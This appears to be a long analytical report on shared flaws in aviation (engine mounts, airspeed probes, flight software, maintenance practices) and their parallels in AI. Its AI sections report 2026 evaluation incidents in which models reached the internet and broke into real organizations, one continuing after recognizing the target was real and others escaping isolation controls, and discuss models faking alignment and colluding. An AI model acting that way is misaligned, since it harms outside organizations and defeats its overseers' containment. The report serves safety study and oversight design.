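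If the NTSB was right, the second slide was a poor backup, because a jam in one changed how the other behaved. Well over 2,000 aircraft had the valve. Boeing redesigned it, and in 2002 the FAA required a new rudder control system by 2008, more than 17 years after the first crash. In the meantime, airlines told pilots to fly slightly faster at low altitude, because at higher speeds the controls on the wings can overcome a fully deflected rudder. The Eastwind crew had been flying fast enough for the wing controls to overcome the rudder.

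### The MD-11's engine mount

The MD-11 is a three-engine aircraft developed from the DC-10. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the engine tore away with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, and the aircraft climbed to only about 30 feet before hitting buildings beyond the runway. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later, according to Homendy's (2026) *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

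Two metal lugs, side by side at the back of each pylon, hold a single steel bearing. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks around the bearing's entire outer ring, which had split in two. The cracks started at a groove on the ring's inner surface. Boeing knew that these rings could crack, but reasoned that if one lug failed, the other would keep the engine attached. But the broken ring changed the loads on both lugs, and both had fatigue cracks when they failed.

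Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account of the earlier warnings. An airline first told Boeing about a broken ring in 2002. The ring had snapped in half and one lug was bent. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the surrounding structure at the next major overhaul, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing's safety reviewers had considered the case.

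In September 2007, a maintenance company found another broken ring, this time with a cracked lug, on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board did review this case and decided it was "not a safety issue". The information that reached the FAA's safety process left out the cracked lug. An FAA adviser testified that the agency might have judged the case very differently if it had known.

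In May 2008, Boeing recommended a redesigned bearing without the groove to airlines in a service letter, a format for routine information. The letter did not mention the lug crack. In an updated letter in 2011, Boeing listed four failures and stated that they would not endanger a flight, but again left out the damage to lugs. Airlines could still replace a worn bearing with another of the old design. UPS read both letters and decided it did not need to act.

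Investigators eventually identified ten earlier failures. Airlines had reported five only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, two to both, and one to neither, so each organization saw only part of the pattern.

Boeing had also relied on mechanics to notice a broken ring. In 2007, it assumed that they would alternate two kinds of visual inspection and so look at the mount every 30 months. UPS's programme required each kind every 72 months, and mechanics had last done both on the accident aircraft in October 2021, four years before the crash. A closer inspection of the lugs was originally due after 19,900 flights. In 2014, Boeing asked the FAA to raise this limit to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. The aircraft crashed after 21,043 flights, so the inspection would have been due before the crash under the original limit. That inspection might have saved the aircraft, but mechanics had found the lug crack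 in 2007 after less than a third as many flights as even the original limit allowed.

The companies disagree about who should have acted. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026) reports that UPS never required the more detailed bearing inspection that Boeing had recommended. UPS replies that Boeing had told it the failure was not a danger to flight, and that Boeing had never added the inspection to the federally approved maintenance schedule. Boeing and FAA officials have acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk. The NTSB expects to publish its conclusions in late 2026 or early 2027, and its finding on probable cause could change this account.

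UPS stopped flying its MD-11s three days after the crash, on Boeing's recommendation, and the FAA grounded the type the next day. A week later, the agency extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10 because their pylons were similar, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). The order covered 167 aircraft on the US register. Many of them were probably in storage, since *MD-11 Grounding Insight*, by the aviation consultancy mba, counts only 58 active MD-11s worldwide just before the crash.

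Inspectors then found displaced bearing rings on three more UPS aircraft and one DC-10, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, an account of the May 2026 hearing. Three out of UPS's fleet of 26 is a high proportion for a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft, so the grounding may have prevented another crash.

After replacing the bearings on its first aircraft, FedEx resumed MD-11 flights on 10 May 2026, according to tracking data cited in Air Data News' *FedEx resumes MD-11 cargo operations after FAA approval*. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx plans to keep flying the type until 2032. UPS retired its MD-11 fleet instead.

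### Airspeed probes on the A330 and A340

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The Airbus A330 and A340 have three, so that the computers can reject one that disagrees with the others, but this does not help if ice blocks several at once.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic. Its airspeed probes gave false readings and the autopilot disconnected. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. It fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

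French investigators learned of about thirty earlier incidents on A330s and A340s since 2003 in which ice had probably blocked at least two probes. Most involved one model of probe, made by Thales. Air France had a series of these incidents from May 2008, and in April 2009 it decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. The first new probes arrived six days before the crash, but the accident aircraft had not yet been fitted with them.

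The Thales probes met the official icing standard, but its tests did not represent ice crystals at such altitudes. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the shared standard and still supply a probe that failed in real conditions.

About 200 of the roughly 1,000 A330s and A340s in service had Thales probes. At the end of August 2009, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to remove the older Thales model and fit probes from another manufacturer, Goodrich, in at least two of the three positions. A newer Thales model could remain in the third. Using two brands reduced the risk of a common failure but did not remove it, because Goodrich probes had also iced up occasionally.

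The same fault happened many times before it contributed to a fatal crash, because crews in the earlier incidents kept control until the readings returned. Those safe outcomes probably also made the fault seem less urgent.

### Flight-control software on the A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down with its autopilot engaged. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that the crew diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need.

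The suspected computer, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), controls surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace the L104 version, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day requiring this before the next flight. An aircraft away from a maintenance base could make up to three flights without passengers to reach one. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall* puts the number of affected aircraft at over 6,000.

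Most of the repairs were quick because airlines could return to the previous software version, L103+. Some computers could load it, while others had to be replaced. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work per aircraft, or $255 in labour. Airbus reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

The FAA had issued its own emergency order on the same day as EASA's, taking most of the requirements directly from the European text. Regulators' reliance on one another had weakened foreign checks on the 737 MAX, but here it helped them correct thousands of aircraft over a weekend. The FAA's order applied to 2,007 American aircraft, of which only about 550 were in a configuration that might need the repair. Differences among aircraft of a supposedly common design therefore limited how many had the suspected flaw.

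The authorities acted on limited evidence. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". EASA thought that, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to break the aircraft's structure. The A320's other type of flight computer might take over too late to help. The repair took only a few hours and might prevent a disaster, so it was reasonable to order it before anyone had proved the cause.

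### An engine-removal shortcut

The Louisville crash resembled an accident in Chicago on 25 May 1979. An American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and pylon during takeoff and crashed soon afterwards, killing 271 people on board and two on the ground. The causes were different. Mechanics had damaged the rear mount of the Chicago plane's pylon during maintenance.

McDonnell Douglas recommended removing the engine before the pylon. American and Continental Airlines removed both together with a forklift, which saved about 200 hours of work per aircraft. If the forklift moved slightly, the pylon could press against the wing fitting and crack. Continental found and repaired such cracks in December 1978 and February 1979. It treated them as its own maintenance errors, and the rules did not clearly require it to report them to the FAA.

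The engine also tore out hydraulic lines as it left the wing, so the slats that provide lift at low speed retracted on that side. The pilots could not see this, and their warnings had failed. They followed the standard procedure for an engine failure and slowed to the prescribed speed, which was now too slow for the damaged wing. The common procedure was good, but it contributed to the crash because it was not written for an aircraft in that condition.

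After the crash, inspectors found similar cracks on several other aircraft at American and Continental. United Airlines had also removed engines and pylons together, but with an overhead hoist, and its aircraft did not have this damage. This difference in method limited the damage to some airlines' fleets and helped investigators identify the cause. The FAA grounded the 138 DC-10s on the US register from 6 June to 13 July and banned the forklift method.

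Both airlines had adopted the same shortcut, so it was a shared practice, although people who favour common standards can fairly point out that the airlines had departed from one. Nobody outside the two companies had tested the method before the airlines used it on passenger aircraft.

### Stall recovery that protected height

To avoid or recover from a stall, pilots have to reduce the angle of attack, which usually means lowering the nose and losing some height. For years, American pilots practised recovering with as little loss of height as possible. FAA test standards specified minimal loss, and some examiners treated 100 feet as the limit. Pilots could pass by adding power and holding the nose up, which may work just before a stall but not once the wings have stalled.

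On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain pulled back on it instead of pushing forward. The crash killed 49 people on board and one on the ground.

Critics often overstate the case against the training. The NTSB concluded that the captain's response was inconsistent with what he had learned and looked more like startle and confusion. But it also found that approach-to-stall training had not prepared the crew for an unexpected full stall. An earlier crash had shown that airline pilots could mishandle a full stall. In 1996, the crew of an ABX Air DC-8 deliberately stalled the aircraft on a test flight in Virginia, failed to recover and crashed, killing all six people on board.

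Nearly every US airline used this kind of training. The FAA clarified its guidance in 2010 and told instructors in 2012 to prioritize reducing the angle of attack over limiting altitude loss. A rule issued in 2013 required practice in full stalls but gave airlines until March 2019 to comply, partly because they needed better simulators. Full stalls are rare in airline service, which probably limited the harm more than anything the airlines changed in those ten years.

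### The same mistake on three engines

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. Overnight, mechanics had replaced the magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil in each engine. They installed all three plugs without rubber seals, and the oil leaked out.

The crew shut down one engine when its oil pressure fell, and turned back. The other two then stopped. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine, which still had some oil because they had shut it down early, and they landed safely at Miami. Having three engines gave almost no protection against an error in a task that mechanics had performed on all of them in one night.

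Eastern had already had about a dozen problems with these plugs and seals since 1981, and had responded mainly by issuing new instructions. Mechanics normally received plugs with the seals already attached. That night, the plugs came from a different store without seals, and the mechanics did not notice.

In 2007, 24 years later, the FAA restricted identical maintenance on aircraft that fly routes far from a diversion airport. An airline may not service two similar critical systems, such as both engines, in the same visit unless different mechanics do the work or a second qualified person supervises. Somebody must also test the work. The rule would not have applied to a short flight to Nassau. Using separate mechanics might not have prevented the incident either, because the two who worked on the aircraft that night used plugs from the same store. The test is the better safeguard because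 it can reveal a leak regardless of who caused it.

### How quickly fleets are corrected

The table shows the time from the first known warning to the date when an order, or the deadline it set, made the main correction mandatory.

| Case | What was shared | Extent | First known warning | Time to compulsory correction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door | Design | More than 100 aircraft | 1972 | 21 months | 346 |
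| 737 rudder valve | Design | More than 2,000 aircraft | 1991 | 17 years | 157 |
| MD-11 engine mount | Design | 58 active MD-11s, plus related types | 2002 | 23 years | 15 |
| A330 and A340 probes | Supplied part | About 200 aircraft | 2003 | 6 years | 228 |
| A320 flight computer | Software | More than 6,000 aircraft | October 2025 | 29 days | 0 |
| DC-10 engine removal | Practice | DC-10s at two airlines | December 1978 | 6 months | 273 |
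| Stall recovery | Practice | Nearly all US airlines | 1996 | 22 years | 50 |
| Identical engine work | Practice | Three engines on one aircraft | 1981 | 26 years, for some routes only | 0 |

The dates of the first warnings are debatable. For example, the 1991 United crash did not reveal at the time that the valve was faulty, and nobody could have predicted from the 2003 probe incidents how badly a later crew would react.

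The number of aircraft does not explain how quickly each fleet was fixed. Airlines fixed thousands of A320s within days, while 58 MD-11s flew for years with a suspect part. The 737 repair was slow because Boeing had to redesign the rudder system. For the MD-11, an improved bearing had been available since 2008, and the delay came from deciding that the old one was safe enough. The DC-10's manufacturer also had a fix for the cargo door before the Paris crash, but the FAA did not require it.

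Grounding aircraft can protect passengers before anyone can fix the fault or even fully explain it. It is expensive, so regulators have usually waited for a fatal accident. The A320 order is an encouraging exception, but it cost little, so it is weak evidence of how regulators would respond if a precaution grounded thousands of aircraft for months.

### What case reports leave out

These cases are in the table because something went badly wrong. When engineers find a shared flaw during a routine inspection, a long public investigation seldom follows, so anyone judging by accident reports alone will overestimate how often such flaws end in disaster.

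Boeing's safety reports give some idea of how many cases are missing. An FAA manager testified at the MD-11 hearing that Boeing submits about 4,000 a year. Boeing classifies about half as potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. At that rate, Boeing's reports would lead to 1,000 to 2,000 directives in twenty years. Many would concern faults unlikely to kill anyone, and some would follow accidents. But each directive corrects an unsafe condition in a shared design, so most shared flaws do not cause a fatal crash as the DC-10's cargo door did.

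Counting every directive as an accident prevented would be equally wrong. The MD-11 bearing shows that reviewers can also dismiss a dangerous flaw. To estimate how often this happens, the FAA could have independent engineers re-examine a random sample of reports that manufacturers had closed without action. The engineers should not know which parts later failed, because knowing would make the early warnings look clearer than they were.

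Accident files can also understate the role of shared flaws. Without the second 737 crash in 1994, the NTSB might never have explained the first. An investigator who blames one crew or one mechanic may not check whether other airlines have the same problem, as Continental's handling of its cracked pylons shows.

The cases also cannot show that a more varied industry would have been safer. Testing this would require comparing flaws in common and uncommon designs, including flaws that never caused an accident.

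### Shared flaws as a share of all deaths

The accidents in the table killed 1,069 people, while all airline accidents since 1972 have killed tens of thousands. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading because the table includes only selected cases.

A partial count is possible for 2008–2022. Barnett and Reig Torra's death rates imply just under 5,000 passenger deaths worldwide in those years, if airlines carried roughly 30 billion passengers in the first ten. The Air France crash killed 216 passengers and the two 737 MAX crashes killed 330, together about 11 per cent of the deaths. Adding the 45 passengers on the Colgan flight raises the share to about 12 per cent, though it is doubtful whether the training caused that crash.

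At least a tenth of passenger deaths in this period therefore happened in accidents to which a flaw shared by many aircraft contributed. The true share may be much higher, because nobody has classified the other accidents in the same way. But the crews' actions also contributed to these crashes. The share also depends heavily on the years chosen. The same three accidents account for about 6 per cent of the deaths in 2008–2017 and about 30 per cent in 2018–2022.

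For a full count, researchers would have to examine every fatal accident in a period chosen in advance. Every airliner is a copy of some design, so almost any accident could qualify under a loose definition. They should therefore count an accident only if other aircraft or operators had the same flaw at the time, and if the accident would probably not have happened without it. At least two people should classify each accident separately, so that readers can see how often they disagree. Even a careful count would measure only the harm from shared flaws. To know whether sharing saves lives on balance, researchers would also need to estimate how many people would have died if airlines had not shared the designs, practices and corrections that made flying safer.

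## Shared practices, shared testers and outside auditors in AI

AI developers build their own models, so they have no equivalent of an aircraft type that many airlines fly. But they train their models with many of the same techniques, follow similar safety policies and hire some of the same outside companies to test them. In 2026, a mistake in one contractor's tests affected four large developers.

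### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Alignment techniques are methods of training or adjusting an AI model so that it behaves as people intend. No technique is reliable enough alone, so developers combine several. Dung and Mai examined how well one technique could make up for another's failure. They picked seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail. For each of the 49 pairs, they judged from published research and their own reasoning whether the condition could make the technique fail.

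Some of the techniques are inexpensive additions to companies' existing training methods. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers like the highly rated ones more often. In training from AI feedback, another AI system rates the answers, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from a less capable supervisor.

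In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner. Researchers who use representation engineering look for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing its own goals.

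| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
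| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

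Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but also differ in important ways. The inexpensive techniques overlap most. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them, so combining these techniques may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness in the table, which makes them a promising combination, but Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

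The table records their judgement. They did not test any models or estimate how likely each condition is, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their text and table also disagree in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as prone to neither. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two, which weakens their case for recommending it as one of the two techniques with the fewest.

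The row about cost also differs from the others because it is a prediction that developers won't use a technique, not that the technique will fail when they do. It belongs in the analysis because a method that nobody adopts can't serve as a backup. But the difference means that Scientist AI looks good partly because nobody has had to make it work in a leading model.

Two techniques can share a weakness without failing in the same cases. Human feedback and debate both rely on a person's judgement, but an opponent's objections in a debate might expose a false claim that would fool someone rating a single answer. To estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause, researchers would have to apply the techniques to similar models, separately and together, and record which kinds of bad behaviour each one missed.

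Dung and Mai mainly consider several techniques protecting one model. Their table also matters for the industry, because many companies now use human feedback as a standard part of training. If models become too capable for people to rate their answers reliably, every company that depends on those ratings will have the same problem.

Developers' safety policies leave more room for variety. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies on how they will test for severe risks and limit them. These policies resemble CRM courses, which cover common topics, although each airline can write its own. If the companies send their models to the same tester, however, their policies provide less variety than they seem to.

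### One tester's mistake at four developers

A company called Irregular tests AI models before developers release them, to see how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers turn off some safeguards for these tests to measure what a model can do. The models are supposed to attack only simulated companies, but in a small number of runs in 2026 they reached the internet and entered the systems of real organizations.

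Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that the three incidents happened in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic found six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models gained access to three organizations' systems. Four of the runs affected the same organization.

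OpenAI (2026) described a similar case on 4 August. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real website, and a model acting on the assumption that it was in a simulation attacked that site. Meta confirmed the next day that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test by Irregular. CNN's Gold quoted Irregular as calling this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

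Google was the last to confirm its incidents, on 18 September. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular said the cause was the same as in the other developers' cases.

Two other incidents that summer had different causes. The models that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got past controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this happened in the company's internal evaluations, so Irregular was not involved. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers deliberately gave models from OpenAI and another developer internet access but didn't clearly tell the models how they could use it.

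| Developer | Made public in 2026 | Who ran the test | How models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 21 July | OpenAI | They got past the isolation controls |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Irregular | Access was open by mistake |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Irregular | Access was open by mistake |
| OpenAI and another developer | August | AISI | Testers allowed access |
| Meta | 5 August | Irregular | Access was open by mistake |
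| Google | 18 September | Irregular | Access was open by mistake |

The developers and Irregular agree that unintended internet access was behind all four of the contractor's cases, but they differ on how narrow the problem was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, the one with the real website's name. Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which had a matching name. The open connection is therefore a better candidate for the common cause than the matching name, which explains only why some models chose a particular target.

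It is also unclear who made the mistake. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that tests of this kind typically have internet access. So part of the problem, besides a wrong setting, may have been what each side assumed the other had arranged.

The Irregular cases came from one faulty test environment, although four announcements over seven weeks made them look like four separate failures. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four developers independently losing control of their models would have been evidence about the models, whereas one faulty test environment is more informative about how the developers managed a supplier. Anyone estimating how often developers fail to contain their models should count these cases as one failure of the test environment.

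The models' behaviour still matters. Irregular says the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into the poorly protected site. Irregular and its customers have an interest in blaming the set-up. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but concedes that one of its models went further than it should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

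### Was it a common-mode failure?

This counts as one flaw repeated across the four companies, like the 737 MAX's flaw at two airlines, because no company's test was a backup for another's.

Within each test, however, several safeguards had a common-mode failure, because one false belief about the internet connection weakened the technical barrier, the models' restraint and human supervision together. The developers could safely turn off the protections they build into public models only if the test was isolated. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models there was no internet access, so the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular did not check the records closely enough to notice that models had left the simulation.

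The models' own judgement was partly independent of that belief. Google's model stopped in all three cases after recognizing that it had reached real companies, and so did the newest of the three Anthropic models. Anthropic's oldest model eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. The third Anthropic model wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation. The models that stopped had already gained access, so their judgement limited the harm but did not prevent it. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

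The fault was hard to notice because it rarely had consequences. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the six. A random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. Irregular adds that a cyberattack test produces records full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring software flags legitimate actions along with harmful ones. Irregular typically has to run thousands of simulations and report the results within two or three days.

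The fault began by April at the latest and lasted until late July, and the search that exposed it began for an unrelated reason. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began looking for similar cases among its own tests on 23 July, identified all three incidents by 24 July, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

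Those dates also show an advantage that a shared tester has in common with a shared aircraft design. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could correct it for all its customers and warn the others within days.

The correction may have introduced a new shared weakness. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a better way to contain them. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular says tests without it can be less realistic. If models now do worse in its tests than they would in a real attack, several developers could underestimate the danger in the same way at the same time.

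AISI faced the same choice after its own incident, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened control of internet access and began monitoring runs in progress. It resumed most testing by 1 October. AISI is a government tester with no commercial customers, so commercial pressure can't fully explain failures to keep models within bounds.

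### Who pays auditors, and who can overrule a developer

Irregular's customers were the companies whose models it tested, and a contractor in that position acts for the developer. Boeing paid the employees to whom the regulator delegated authority, but they acted for the regulator, which could take that authority back.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to depend less on the companies they audit, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

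These rules address bias, which is a danger when an auditor's next contract depends on pleasing a developer. They would probably not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because Irregular gained nothing from leaving its tests connected to the internet, and the incidents embarrassed it as well as its customers. Irregular needed someone to check its work, regardless of who was paying.

How much an auditor would have found depends on how much the audit relied on the developer's own statements. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers soon move to the second level, where auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Auditors at the highest level could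 rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

An auditor who relied on Anthropic's description of the tests would have been told that they were isolated, because Anthropic sincerely believed they were. Foreign regulators had a similar problem when they reviewed the 737 MAX from documents that left out what MCAS could do. More honesty from Anthropic would not have exposed the mistake, because someone had to try the connection to discover it.

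Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For a cyberattack test, an obvious assumption would be that the model cannot reach the internet. But a finding can lapse only if someone notices the assumption is false, so the auditor would also need to keep checking it.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy AI tests, suggests a more modest improvement. A tester should record the configuration it used for every run, so that if it later discovers an error, it can tell each customer which results are affected. Airlines need similar records to know which of their aircraft contain a part that an airworthiness directive orders them to replace.

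Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees company accountants in the United States, to supervise the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the body could punish poor auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. Its power would be over auditors, whereas an aviation regulator can also ground aircraft. The proposal encourages developers to accept audits through incentives such as government purchasing rules and insurance.

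An auditor of auditors would itself be a shared assessor, so a mistake in its standards could affect every audit. Brundage and colleagues call for separate studies of how good the audits are, which could reveal such a mistake.

They also want many more auditing organizations, and suggest that those without enough expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. Subcontracting could recreate the problem with Irregular in a form that is harder to see. If five auditors subcontract their cyberattack tests to one specialist, developers with different auditors still have the same tester, just as two aircraft types can carry the same supplier's sensor. Accreditation rules could require auditors to name their subcontractors, which would at least make the dependence visible.

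### Reporting AI incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, joint guidance for handling incidents in AI training and testing. It sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which concern reporting. A company should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

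The agencies define a control incident as an AI system taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a computer system. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a control incident, the AI system is the source of the harm. The guidance also covers near misses, which posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

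The Irregular cases probably qualify as control incidents. The developers had asked for attacks on simulated targets, and Irregular says nobody told the models to attack the real website. The definition depends on what the operator instructed, so a model's actions would still count even if it mistakenly believed the target was simulated. A common definition would help researchers count incidents the same way at every company. ICAO and IATA don't share one for airline accidents, so they report different numbers for the same year.

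Some of the technical advice addresses what went wrong at Irregular. Operators should restrict models to an approved list of network connections and expect the models to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Before restarting a model after an incident, they should check that the barriers and monitors work. The agencies leave companies to decide how to do most of this, so developers can follow the same guidance without all installing the same software.

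The guidance also recommends outside auditors, but leaves the main decision with the developer. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should start or resume a training run or test only if their own senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The guidance does not give an auditor who disagrees the power to stop them.

Companies should voluntarily report incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST, the US standards agency, and the NSA, an intelligence agency. Neither centre licenses AI developers, so companies may be more willing to report to them, as pilots were more willing to report to NASA than to the FAA. But FAA rules also protect pilots who report. Voluntary guidance can't protect AI companies or their employees in a similar way, because it doesn't bind the regulators and courts that might penalize them, so a company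 that reports a break-in may be providing evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

The aviation scheme also accepts reports directly from individual pilots and mechanics, while the new guidance asks organizations to share information. An engineer who finds a fault may therefore have to persuade managers to report it. This could matter most for near misses, which managers can more easily leave unreported because nobody outside the company knows about them.

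Confidentiality between companies delayed public reporting of the Irregular incidents. Irregular told the developers in late July but waited to publish its own account until the relevant customers had commented. By then it had corrected the fault, so the delay did not leave those customers exposed, but it kept other testers from learning how widespread the fault was. A central office that received each report in July could have seen that the incidents had the same cause, and could have warned other testers without naming any company.

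AI incident reports could eventually be more informative than those in aviation, because tests leave a detailed record of what a model did. Anthropic could search months of runs for a problem it had only just thought of, whereas a pilot's report depends on what the pilot noticed and remembers. However, outsiders need access to the records. Anthropic said it could initially release only one lightly edited record, to protect the organizations whose systems its models had entered, and it was arranging for METR to review all the records. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share such evidence, so they do not have to negotiate access after each incident.

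## Whether AI meets the conditions that made standardization work in aviation

People who want AI developers to copy aviation usually mean its shared practices, such as common procedures, joint training and pooled reports of mistakes. Whether these would work for AI depends partly on why they worked for airliners.

### The argument for copying aviation

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report from the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether competition was pushing companies to put AI into aircraft before it was safe. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, writes that Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little sign that it was. Companies used AI to plan routes and predict maintenance, but kept it out of flight control and hesitated to expand its use before regulators set standards. They also avoided competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement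 implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus retracted it. Hunt recommended investing more in testing AI, setting common standards among regulators, and sharing more information about failures.

The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommends aviation's methods for AI in general. It proposes licences for the people who build or operate AI systems, and teamwork training modelled on crew resource management (CRM). It also calls for two databases, a confidential one where AI professionals could raise concerns and another for the public.

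In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (October 2024), Higgins, an aviation safety researcher, proposed an AI counterpart of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers to the company and to a joint organization, which would look for trends before they led to disasters. Higgins thinks AI companies are working on safety separately, as early aviation companies did.

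These proposals rest on four premises:

1. Shared practices caused much of aviation's improvement.
2. Dangerous AI failures will show up in reports or data before they cause a disaster.
3. Competing companies will share what they learn.
4. A lesson from one company's AI system will apply to the others.

Shared practices made flying safer, though only a few, such as fitting terrain-warning equipment, have a measured effect on accidents. Hunt's findings suggest that rivals can cooperate on safety, but they come from an industry with strict certification and customers who can learn about crashes from the news. Most AI products need no comparable approval before release. Airlines can also easily apply each other's lessons because they fly the same types of aircraft, whereas each AI developer trains its own models.

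The premise about early warning is the most doubtful for severe risks. Users would report false or upsetting answers they notice through Higgins's button, but a criminal who gets a model's help with a cyberattack will not report it.

### Why jetliners became reliable

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, explains aviation's success in a way that suggests it would be harder to copy. Regulators accept calculations that a new airliner's critical systems will almost never fail, although no test could last long enough to confirm them. Downer's 2017 paper "The Aviation Paradox" starts from the puzzle of why these calculations turn out to be roughly right.

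In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains why they ought to be wrong. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. To make it ten times as reliable, they must also foresee events that are ten times rarer. Tests and models always simplify the world, so at some point the system will meet a condition that nobody thought to include.

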